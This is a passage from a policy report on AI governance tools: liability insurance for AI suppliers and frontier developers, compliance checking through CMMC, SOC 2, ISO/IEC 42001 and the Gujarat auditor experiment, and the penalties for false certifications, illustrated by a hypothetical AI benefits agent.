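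Insurers tried to limit moral hazard through policy terms. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes early policies that excluded losses if the customer had let its security fall below its level when the policy began. Such a term gives a company good reason to maintain its security, but the insurer may learn of a lapse only after an attack.

Even after an attack, the insurer sometimes doesn't learn which safeguards were missing. Insurers often provide a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and Schwarcz and Wolff explain that some of these lawyers don't want anyone to record the missing safeguards, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. A lawyer might similarly advise the example AI supplier not to write down why its agent gave people the wrong filing date.

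In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. A surge in claims from these attacks surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. CSIS wants insurers to have more influence over AI safety, but it accepts much of the criticism and treats cyber insurance as a warning. It also repeats the charge that insurers helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

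Schwarcz and Wolff explain well why insurers had so little influence. But they do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so their article cannot show how large insurance's effect was.

### The evidence that cyber insurers helped

Insurers have become more demanding since the ransomware losses. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers now agree on requiring some controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but she gives no figures. Schwarcz and Wolff also acknowledge that many insurers require it. It is unclear how many companies would have adopted it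 anyway, since regulators and software companies were pressing for it in the same years.

Most of the numbers in this debate are loss ratios, or claims as a percentage of premiums. Trout reports that cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost them about $3 billion. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic, and has since returned to its earlier level. He concludes that insurers price cyber risk well across the market.

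These figures show that many insurers made money, but they don't measure whether customers became safer. If claims stay at $60 million while premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the loss ratio falls from 60% to 30% even if customers suffer as many attacks as before. After 2020 insurers raised premiums and tightened their requirements at about the same time, so one cannot tell from loss ratios alone which change made them fall. Insurers also exclude or cap some of the largest losses. Trout accepts that this contributed to their profits, and that good results across the market are weak evidence that insurers priced each customer's risk accurately.

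Low claims may also reflect selection. An insurer that accepts only well-run companies will pay few claims, even if its requirements change nothing. The same objection applies to claims data on companies with Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate.

Car insurance offers better evidence. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, a selection effect, but they also became 30% safer after signing up. Cyber insurers could attempt something similar because policies renew on different dates. If an insurer introduced a new requirement in January, customers renewing that month would have to meet it eleven months before those renewing in December, and the insurer could compare the two groups' claims in between. Neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff cite such a study of multi-factor authentication.

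### Trout's reply

Trout agrees that cyber insurers struggled to judge individual companies but thinks they have improved. He points out that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and get information from cloud providers. CSIS states that underwriters never acquired tools to examine their customers' internal security. Both may be partly right, because an external scan can find an unpatched server but may miss an old account without multi-factor authentication.

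AI insurers could have an easier time in one respect because, as Trout notes, they can test a live AI system cheaply. An insurer could ask the benefits agent 20 questions every week, as any claimant might, and would learn far more than from an annual form.

Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that even a premium based only on a company's size and industry rises as the company does more business, and so discourages it from expanding too fast. This is a reasonable argument about a developer racing to release a powerful model, but it is weaker for the benefits agent. If the premium rises with the number of answers, a careful answer adds as much to it as a careless one, and the supplier could reduce it by helping fewer people.

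Trout largely agrees with his critics about the lawyers and wants legislation. If companies must disclose incidents and the law makes clear who is responsible, they gain less by hiding the evidence. His example is workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better technology also made factories safer. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all had ties to AIUC, make a similar argument about cars in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that insurers' crash tests and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Insurers founded their crash-testing institute only in 1959, so they can claim credit for only part of that fall.

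Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument about prices, but Trout has the better one about conditions of cover. An insurer has to know that the control cuts the risk from 4% to 2% to offer the right discount in the earlier example, but it can make the control a condition if it knows the control is worth having and can check that it is in place. An AI insurer could do that now by requiring the supplier to retest its agent whenever the underlying model changes, without knowing exactly how many claims the tests would prevent.

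### Insuring frontier developers

Insurers have much less influence over the companies that build the most powerful models, because the policies are small compared with the possible losses. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company.

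A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth $100 million a year to society. A developer with $20 billion to lose would save only $20 million. An insurer with a $300 million policy would save $300,000, so it would have no financial reason to offer a discount larger than that. If the precaution cost $50 million, the developer would be unlikely to take it, with or without insurance.

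Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed what any plausible insurance policy would cover, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation, as a remedy for uninsurable risks.

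Large companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive creates little moral hazard, because the losses stay within the same group of companies. But it also involves no outsider who could object to a dangerous release, so Trout would bar developers from using captives to meet an insurance requirement.

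Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI protects customers against intellectual property claims. Suppose the example supplier pays its developer $200,000 a year on similar terms, and a fault in the model costs claimants $1.2 million. The supplier could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The supplier's insurer might pay most of the rest, but it has no contract with the developer, which could have prevented the fault.

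The same fault could affect many insured companies at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have an independent 4% chance of a $5 million claim each year, it can expect about 40 claims a year, and between 28 and 52 in most years. If all 1,000 depend on the same model and fail together, the insurer has no claims in 96% of years and $5 billion of claims in the other 4%. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a $5 billion year.

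Insurers can protect themselves by excluding failures in the developer's model from coverage, as Trout and colleagues recommend, but this weakens one of Trout's best arguments for insurance. He explains that a fire insurer covering a whole neighbourhood has good reason to make each house safer, because it also pays when a fire spreads next door. An insurer with thousands of customers using one model would have a similar reason to press the developer for improvements, but only if it had to pay when the model failed.

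### A mutual or a mandate

Trout's preferred solution is for frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The developers would share the cost of safety research and check one another's practices, since an accident at one company could damage them all. He bases the proposal on the nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute to inspect their plants. The insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

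The nuclear record is less reassuring than it first appears. Trout acknowledges that when the accident happened, the operators already had liability insurance from an insurer that monitored its customers. He also stresses that the industry's inspectors were effective partly because a federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence. An AI mutual would also have few members to share losses. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, whereas five AI developers splitting a $10 billion loss equally would each owe $2 billion. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks and expects the benefit to come from closer monitoring.

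The members of a mutual might also prefer low standards. In many lawsuits the injured person has to prove negligence, often by showing that a company fell short of normal industry practice. Trout warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping normal practice undemanding. He therefore favours liability without proof of fault, at least for catastrophes.

If developers don't form a mutual, Trout would have the government require them to buy insurance. He thinks the design of this requirement matters a great deal, and compares a version he expects to fail with one he supports.

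| Term | The mandate Trout expects to fail | The mandate he supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophes | Insurers may exclude them | Policies must cover named ones, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |

The weaker mandate would mostly lead insurers to compete on price and wait for claims, while the largest developers used their captive insurers. The stronger one would force somebody to study catastrophes in advance, but the required cover may be impossible to buy. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, or $18–30 million a year for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The government would then have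 to push insurers into a joint pool, or threaten to do so to persuade developers to form a mutual. Either would take a lot of government action, although the appeal of insurance is that it leaves regulation to the market.

Even if an insurer provided $2 billion of cover for the $100 billion catastrophe, the precaution in that example would save it only $2 million a year, while society would gain $100 million. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. A developer would make regular payments to investors, whose money would be held as collateral in case a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a developer's licence. The bonds might provide much more money for victims, but their investors would be less likely than a specialist insurer to inspect a developer's safety work.

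The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. CSIS objects that reactors are few and in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Trout's narrower mandate partly answers this objection because it applies only to developers, but someone would still have to work out which of several thousand losses came from the same fault.

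Weil and Arnold (2025) raised a more basic problem in comments to a California policy group. They argued that insurance probably won't make developers pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so on its own it creates almost no liability for an insurer to price.

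## How compliance is checked

The benefits agency, the bank, the funder and the insurer all rely on the example supplier's promises, and somebody has to check whether it keeps them. The supplier can sign a statement, hand over documents, pay an auditor or let someone test the agent, either once or continuously. A buyer who relies on the cheapest of these checks mostly learns what the supplier already believes about itself.

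| Method | Rough cost for the benefits agent | What it can detect | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An hour of a manager's time | Very little, unless the manager looks before signing | The supplier |
| Document review | A day or two of a reviewer's time | Missing policies, contradictions, a certificate for another product | The buyer |
| Certification audit | Often tens of thousands of dollars, plus staff time | Whether staff follow the procedures, judging from interviews and a sample of records | The supplier, which also picks the auditor |
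| Technical testing | $3,000 for 300 questions | Wrong answers from the version under test | Whoever wants the result |
| Continuous monitoring | About $10,400 a year for 20 questions a week | Large changes between audits | The buyer or insurer, or the supplier if the contract requires it |

Suppose the supplier's engineers forget to update a filing date in the rules database. The manager who signs the attestation doesn't know, and a reviewer sees only a sensible procedure for updating rules. An auditor who samples five rule changes might notice that nobody approved the latest one, but only if the sample includes it. A test would catch the error if a question concerned that date. But no benefits question would reveal that a former employee can still open claimants' files. An auditor could find that by comparing the list of accounts with the payroll.

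Monitoring works best for sudden failures. Suppose the agency asks 20 questions a week and investigates whenever at least two answers contain a material error. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, there would be less than one false alarm a year on average. If a new model raised the rate to 10%, the errors would trigger an investigation in about 61% of weeks, so the agency would probably know within two weeks. A rise to 2% would trigger one in only 6% of weeks, so the agency still needs its larger quarterly review.

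### From guidance to a contract duty

American defence contracting has the longest record of a voluntary security text becoming binding before anyone properly checked compliance. In 2015, NIST published Special Publication 800-171, which describes how organisations outside government should protect controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Later that year the Pentagon wrote the text into a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. Contractors had to impose the same duty on subcontractors that handled the information.

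Contractors judged their own compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place. From November 2020 the Pentagon made contractors post a score in a government database, but it set no minimum, so a company could report a low score and still win work.

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 to check these claims. It has three levels, the first of which covers basic contract information and relies on self-assessment. Level 2 covers CUI and the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. According to SecurityWeek, it can require either a self-assessment or an outside assessment. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 more requirements.

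| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | The Pentagon proposes the programme rule |
| 16 December 2024 | The final programme rule takes effect |
| 10 September 2025 | The Pentagon publishes the rule that puts CMMC into contracts |
| 10 November 2025 | Phase one begins, with self-assessments |
| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends phase two, under which outside assessments would have begun on 10 November 2026 |

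The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) came almost eight years after contractors were supposed to have met the security requirements. CMMC remains in phase one. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), the department's own account of the suspension, stresses that contractors must still meet those requirements, but the Pentagon has postponed most of the checking.

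### Working out the 110-point score

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much the gap matters. A contractor that met none of the requirements would score −203. The programme rule allows partial credit on two requirements, one of which is multi-factor authentication. A contractor loses five points if it has no multi-factor authentication, and three if it has it only for remote users and administrators.

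Suppose the example supplier wants a defence contract that involves CUI. Its IT manager finds three small gaps and reports a score of 107. An outside assessor then finds three more.

| Gap | Points lost | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Screens do not lock when idle | 1 | IT manager |
| Staff can reuse old passwords | 1 | IT manager |
| The system allows unlimited failed logins | 1 | IT manager |
| Multi-factor authentication covers only remote users and administrators | 3 | Assessor |
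| Staff have more access than their jobs require | 3 | Assessor |
| Known software flaws go unfixed for months | 5 | Assessor |

The correct score is 110 − 14 = 96. The rule lets a company hold a conditional Level 2 status for up to 180 days while it fixes its gaps, provided it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum. The supplier scores well above 88 but still does not qualify, because a company may postpone fixing only one-point gaps, with one narrow exception for encryption. A competitor with 22 one-point gaps would score exactly 88 and could receive the conditional status, as long as none of its gaps was among the few that the rule never lets a company postpone.

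The scoring rule thus avoids the fault in the bank's questionnaire, where a good total hid failures on critical questions. The score in the database doesn't have this protection, so a buyer who saw 107 there couldn't know about the other three gaps.

### Reported scores and assessed scores

Some reported scores are far too high. MorseCorp, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, according to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company that its score was −142, but the company didn't correct the reported figure for almost another year. It later settled a fraud case. Cases that reach prosecutors are likely to be extreme, so this one doesn't show how inaccurate a typical score is.

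A survey of 302 contractors in May 2026 gives a broader picture, though only of what they believe. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that their average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%, and only 1% felt completely ready for certification. Confidence may have fallen because companies checked themselves more carefully as outside assessments approached. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and gains from contractors' doubts. Even so, the average contractor surveyed reported a score 37 points below the minimum for conditional status, more than eight years after the deadline to comply.

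The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had failed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it also reported that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government's official one. It blamed a conflict of interest that exists inside any company, because IT staff who report gaps to their managers may appear to be reporting their own failures. The engineer who keeps the example supplier's incident log would have the same conflict.

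### Too few assessors

Poireault (2026) reports in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that the Pentagon expected about 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment under phase two. By August 2026, the Cyber AB counted just over 110 assessment firms, 1,100 certified assessors and about 2,000 Level 2 certificates.

Certificates last three years, so 80,000 companies would need nearly 27,000 assessments a year. Each assessment takes at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 366 teams. If each team completed one assessment every two weeks, or 25 a year, they would complete about 9,200 in total. The Cyber AB wants to cut the minimum to two assessors, which would raise the total to 13,750, about half of what the programme would need.

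The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of third-party assessors instead of around 100. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, cited the shortage as one reason for the suspension. A buyer that plans to require outside assessment of AI systems would do well to count the qualified assessors before setting a date.

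### What the checking costs

The Pentagon's other reason was cost. When it issued the programme rule, it estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with $37,000 for a self-assessment. The Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification costs about $593,800 per small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

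Much of the money that companies complain about pays for the security itself. The Pentagon asked contractors for comments after the suspension, and Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 replies. Contractors often named software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information they had to protect. Some did object to assessors' fees. But a company that buys secure software only because an assessor is coming had been promising that security since 2017. Self-assessment had let it delay paying for it.

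The complaints about paperwork are more convincing. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same standard, found that multi-factor authentication, access limits, monitoring and prompt software fixes improved its security most. It found that writing policies for protections an assessor could have checked directly helped least. It also wrote some of its documents to match the words assessors would look for. Similarly, an assessor who can question the benefits agent has little need for a policy promising accurate answers.

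Defence contractors can bill the government for some of these costs, so taxpayers bear part of them. A supplier with no government contract has to pass the costs on to its customers or absorb them from its profits.

Another problem with CMMC is that an assessment describes a system on one date, and a company that then makes a significant change needs another complete assessment. The Cyber AB warned that this discourages companies from improving their security. It proposed "delta" assessments, which examine only what has changed, and lighter checks for companies that monitor themselves continuously. The problem would be worse for AI, where a full audit every time the developer replaced the benefits agent's model would be excessive. The retest rules described earlier would fit better.

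Davies also wants less reliance on checks at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October a task force set out options that included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for other certificates and a narrower restart of phase two, but the Pentagon had approved none of them by the end of the month. In the meantime it relies on self-assessments and selected government inspections. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors surveyed already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin, a firm in the CMMC business, ran the survey, so the true share may be lower.

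### Extending the requirements to AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to build on CMMC by writing a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The act became law on 18 December 2025, seven months before the Pentagon suspended CMMC's phase two. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework to cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, and theft of systems or data. The Pentagon must then change its contract rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

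Section 1513 could turn parts of a frontier safety framework into a contract duty. Developers already promise to guard their model weights, and the section expressly covers weights, source code and training data. It does not cover whether a model's answers are correct or safe, so a developer could comply fully and still supply an agent that invents filing dates.

The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC also began with a defence authorisation act, for fiscal 2020, and took years to reach contracts. That act became law in December 2019, and CMMC's first phase started in November 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031.

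Section 1513 required the Pentagon to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. No framework, draft contract clause or status update under that section appears to be public. A companion provision, Section 1512, concerns the department's own use of AI. It required a security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Neither document appears to be public. The Pentagon may have sent some of these documents to Congress privately.

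Two things are likely to slow the work. Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC, and the part of CMMC that provides outside checks is now on hold. The Pentagon's leaders also put speed first. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts Section 1513 with Secretary Hegseth's January memo on AI, in which he accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the cost of slowing AI down, so officials who agree with the memo could write a very light framework and still follow the law.

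Another provision, Section 1533, gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to produce a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful model that a few specialists use for sensitive work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in October senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and guidance for large AI contractors. The guidance would be voluntary, as SP 800-171 was at first.

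### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 audits

A bank cannot send government assessors, so it usually asks for a private report or certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants call this an "attestation", but it involves an outside check, unlike a supplier's own signed statement.

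Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. If the company says it removes former employees' access within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when each account was closed.

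The bank should read the description of the system and the list of exceptions (cases where a control failed) as well as the auditor's opinion. It should also check whether the report excludes any companies. The example supplier could obtain a clean Type 2 report that covers only security and excludes the model's developer. That report would be good evidence about passwords and access, but it would provide no evidence about benefits advice.

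An ISO/IEC 42001 audit deals more directly with AI. In the first stage, the auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to see whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the documented management system. For the benefits agent, the auditor would check whether the supplier assessed the risk of wrong filing dates, chose a treatment and reviewed the result. The standard doesn't require the auditor to ask the agent any benefits questions.

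The quality of the auditor matters too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. An unaccredited firm can still sell a document it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a buyer should check the issuer's accreditation as well as the certificate's scope. Counts of valid certificates from ISO's yearly survey are approximate because certification bodies report their figures voluntarily.

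The AIUC-1 certificate adds repeated technical tests, which neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires.

### When the audited company pays

In all these schemes, including CMMC, the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, and buyers who rely on a lenient report may never find out that it was lenient. Professional rules reduce the problem. Accreditation bodies can withdraw an auditor's status, and certification bodies cannot audit a management system on which they recently gave advice. But the client can still look for a more lenient auditor.

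Companies that sell audit-preparation software also have an interest in their customers passing quickly. In March 2026 TechCrunch reported that an anonymous writer had accused Delve, a start-up selling such software, of "fake compliance". The writer alleged that Delve produced evidence of board meetings and tests that had never happened, and that audit firms approved the results with little checking. Delve denied the accusations, saying that it supplied templates, that independent auditors issued the reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network.

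An anonymous accusation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and templates like Delve's are common in the industry. But the arrangement Delve describes in its reply deserves a buyer's attention, because an auditor who depends on a software company for referrals has a reason to keep that company's customers happy. The bank could ask the example supplier who recommended its auditor, then pick two items of evidence from the report and ask to see the original records.

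### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a study done with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

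The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half into a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- a separate team repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements

The researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, so they could check auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

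Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more honestly where the pool had assigned and paid them. That makes it unlikely that reporting improved only because the new system attracted better auditors. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not show how much each contributed.

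The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. More honest reports presumably made it riskier to break the limit. This is unusually strong evidence that better checking can change what companies do, although these plants faced a legal limit enforced by a regulator.

### What AI assessors could borrow

The repeat measurements would be the easiest part to copy. After an assessor marks the benefits agent's 300 test answers, a second benefits officer could re-mark a random 60, which would take 10 hours and cost $600. If the first assessor had passed 15 wrong answers, there would be about a 97% chance that the second officer's sample included at least one of them. If the first had passed only three, the chance would be about one in two. An assessor who expected this check on every job would take a considerable risk by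 passing wrong answers.

This works only if the supplier keeps the agent's answers and records the model version, because an AI agent may change within a few days, whereas readings from a smokestack stay much the same.

Buyers would have to cooperate to assign assessors from a pool. The benefits agency could charge each bidder a fixed fee and use the money to pay assessors chosen at random from a list of qualified assessors. Banks could do the same through a trade body. All the buyers would have to refuse reports from outside the pool, or suppliers would keep hiring the assessors they liked best. The Cyber AB has suggested a similar arrangement for defence contractors, with a vetted list of security testers and either shared costs or controlled prices, though its aim was to make testing affordable.

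Random assignment also has drawbacks. Few people are qualified to test AI agents, so a draw could assign a specialist in image recognition to assess an agent that gives benefits advice. The pool would therefore need separate lists by subject. Suppliers would also worry about showing their systems to an assessor who worked for a competitor last month. Both problems would be worst for frontier models, which few outsiders can test and whose developers guard them closely.

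Paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to check results against. Benefits officers can usually agree on whether a filing date is right, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's AI risk assessment is "adequate". The Gujarat method would therefore suit tests of an agent's answers much better than audits under ISO/IEC 42001. For those audits, a buyer could still have a second auditor re-examine the same sample of records, since both should agree on facts such as whether a manager signed a release form before the release.

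## What happens when the promise is broken

Suppose the benefits agency reviews 1,000 of the agent's live answers and finds 40 material errors. The contract allows 15, so the supplier is in breach. The consequences depend heavily on what the supplier has said about its agent. It may lose the contract even if it was honest about the agent's flaws. If it told the agency, a funder or an insurer something untrue, it may also owe several times the money it received, or lose its insurance.

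### Ending a contract or a grant

The agency would normally start with a cure notice, a letter that identifies the failure and gives the supplier a fixed time, often ten days, to correct it. The supplier can fix a wrong date in its rules database within ten days, but it can't show that the error rate has fallen, because the next quarterly review is months away. So the contract should define what counts as a cure, such as passing a fresh 300-question test. Under GSA's clause, the agency could suspend the agent in the meantime.

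If the supplier doesn't fix the breach, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement. If the contract has two years left at about $3.3 million a year and a replacement costs $4 million a year, the supplier would owe about $1.3 million. Other agencies could also see the termination when they consider the supplier for new work.

Agencies have reasons to avoid ending a contract when a supplier breaks its AI terms. They lose the service while they look for another supplier. If a court later finds that the agency had no good cause, the agency usually has to pay for the supplier's work as if it had ended the contract for its own convenience. An official may well prefer to let a poor contract expire. There appear to be no public figures on how often agencies end contracts over AI terms.

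The bank can sue for damages, but only for its own losses, and its contract probably caps the amount it can recover. If a wrong answer costs an account holder $3,000 and the bank sends her $50 as an apology, the bank's loss is $50.

A research funder can begin with milder measures. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it can switch a recipient from advance payments to reimbursements, so the recipient has to spend its own money first. Under OJP's terms, the funder may also withhold money, disallow costs, or suspend or end the award. As mentioned earlier, agencies almost never withhold money for failures of substance. OJP's terms fit that pattern. OJP tells recipients to expect an immediate freeze if a grant manager misses the deadline for financial training, but says only that it "may" act on failures in general.

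### A cancelled insurance policy

In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an application for cyber insurance from Travelers. He also signed an attestation about the company's use of multi-factor authentication. The policy began on 4 April, with a limit of $1 million. In May criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022).

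After investigating, Travelers alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall. Travelers denied the claim and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. Within two months, ICS agreed with Travelers that the policy was void "from its inception" and covered no past, present or future claims by anyone, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

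ICS settled, so no judge decided whether its answers were false or how much protection the form required. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* explains that an insurer can generally rescind over an unintentional misstatement if the truth would have changed its decision to offer cover. The misstatement doesn't have to concern the cause of the claim. State laws differ on both points, so a company should get advice before it settles as quickly as ICS did.

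The example supplier has a similar problem, because its finance director probably told the insurer, wrongly, that the company informs people affected by the agent's errors. If 400 people later claim $1.2 million over a wrong filing date, the insurer could argue that it would have refused the policy had it known the truth. Rescission would leave the supplier, which has $9 million in revenue, to pay the claims itself, and some of the 400 people might get nothing even though they had no part in the false answer.

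Lockton, an insurance broker, reports that cyber insurers increasingly cite wrong answers as a reason not to pay, but it gives no figures. A search of court cases would miss most disputes, because an insurer can refuse a claim by letter and a small company may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

### The False Claims Act

The most expensive consequences come from the False Claims Act. Under this law, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. It applies to the supplier's agency contract and its research grant, but not to its sale to the bank.

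Suppose the supplier invoices the agency for $280,000 each month and certifies on every invoice that it has tested the version of the agent in use. In May the developer replaces the underlying model. The supplier's engineer emails its finance director that nobody has tested the new version, but the director sends the next invoice with the usual certification.

The certification is false because it describes a test that never happened. A promise to test in the future would be much weaker evidence of fraud. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case against the city of Detroit, which had agreed in its funding terms to follow federal transport rules. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the city because a promise of future compliance cannot support this kind of claim. An agency that wants to use the Act to enforce its testing requirement should therefore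 ask for a statement about completed tests with each invoice.

The government must also prove knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth but not an honest mistake. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed. A company that privately thought it was breaking a vague rule can't defend itself with a reasonable interpretation its lawyers found afterwards. The engineer's email would be strong evidence against the supplier. But the government would still have to show that the statement was false, which remains difficult if the supplier certified only that it "follows the NIST AI RMF".

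Finally, the false statement must be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and warned against using the Act to punish ordinary breaches of contract. If an agency knows that a supplier has skipped its tests and keeps paying, the supplier has a good argument that the tests were not material.

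An agency can't make a term material just by calling it material. OJP declares all its award conditions material, including the one on texting while driving. A court is unlikely to believe that OJP would refuse to pay because a recipient broke that condition. A benefits agency would have a much better case if it had already withheld payment on an invoice because a test report was missing.

### Who brings the cases

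Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15–30%. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 such lawsuits in the year to September 2025, and the government opened 401 investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The number of lawsuits was a record, as was the total of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. More than $5.7 billion of that total came from health care cases.

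Whistleblowers matter so much because outsiders can rarely tell whether the work matches the certification. In the example, the engineer who keeps the incident log is best placed to sue.

Defendants have challenged this system as unconstitutional. A federal appeals court rejected one argument on 1 September 2026, but others remain open, and cases are pending in two more appeals courts (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). If the defendants win, the government would have to find most false certifications itself.

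### Four cybersecurity settlements

Cybersecurity cases offer the closest precedent for AI safety frameworks. They mostly concern SP 800-171, the security text in the Pentagon's contracts.

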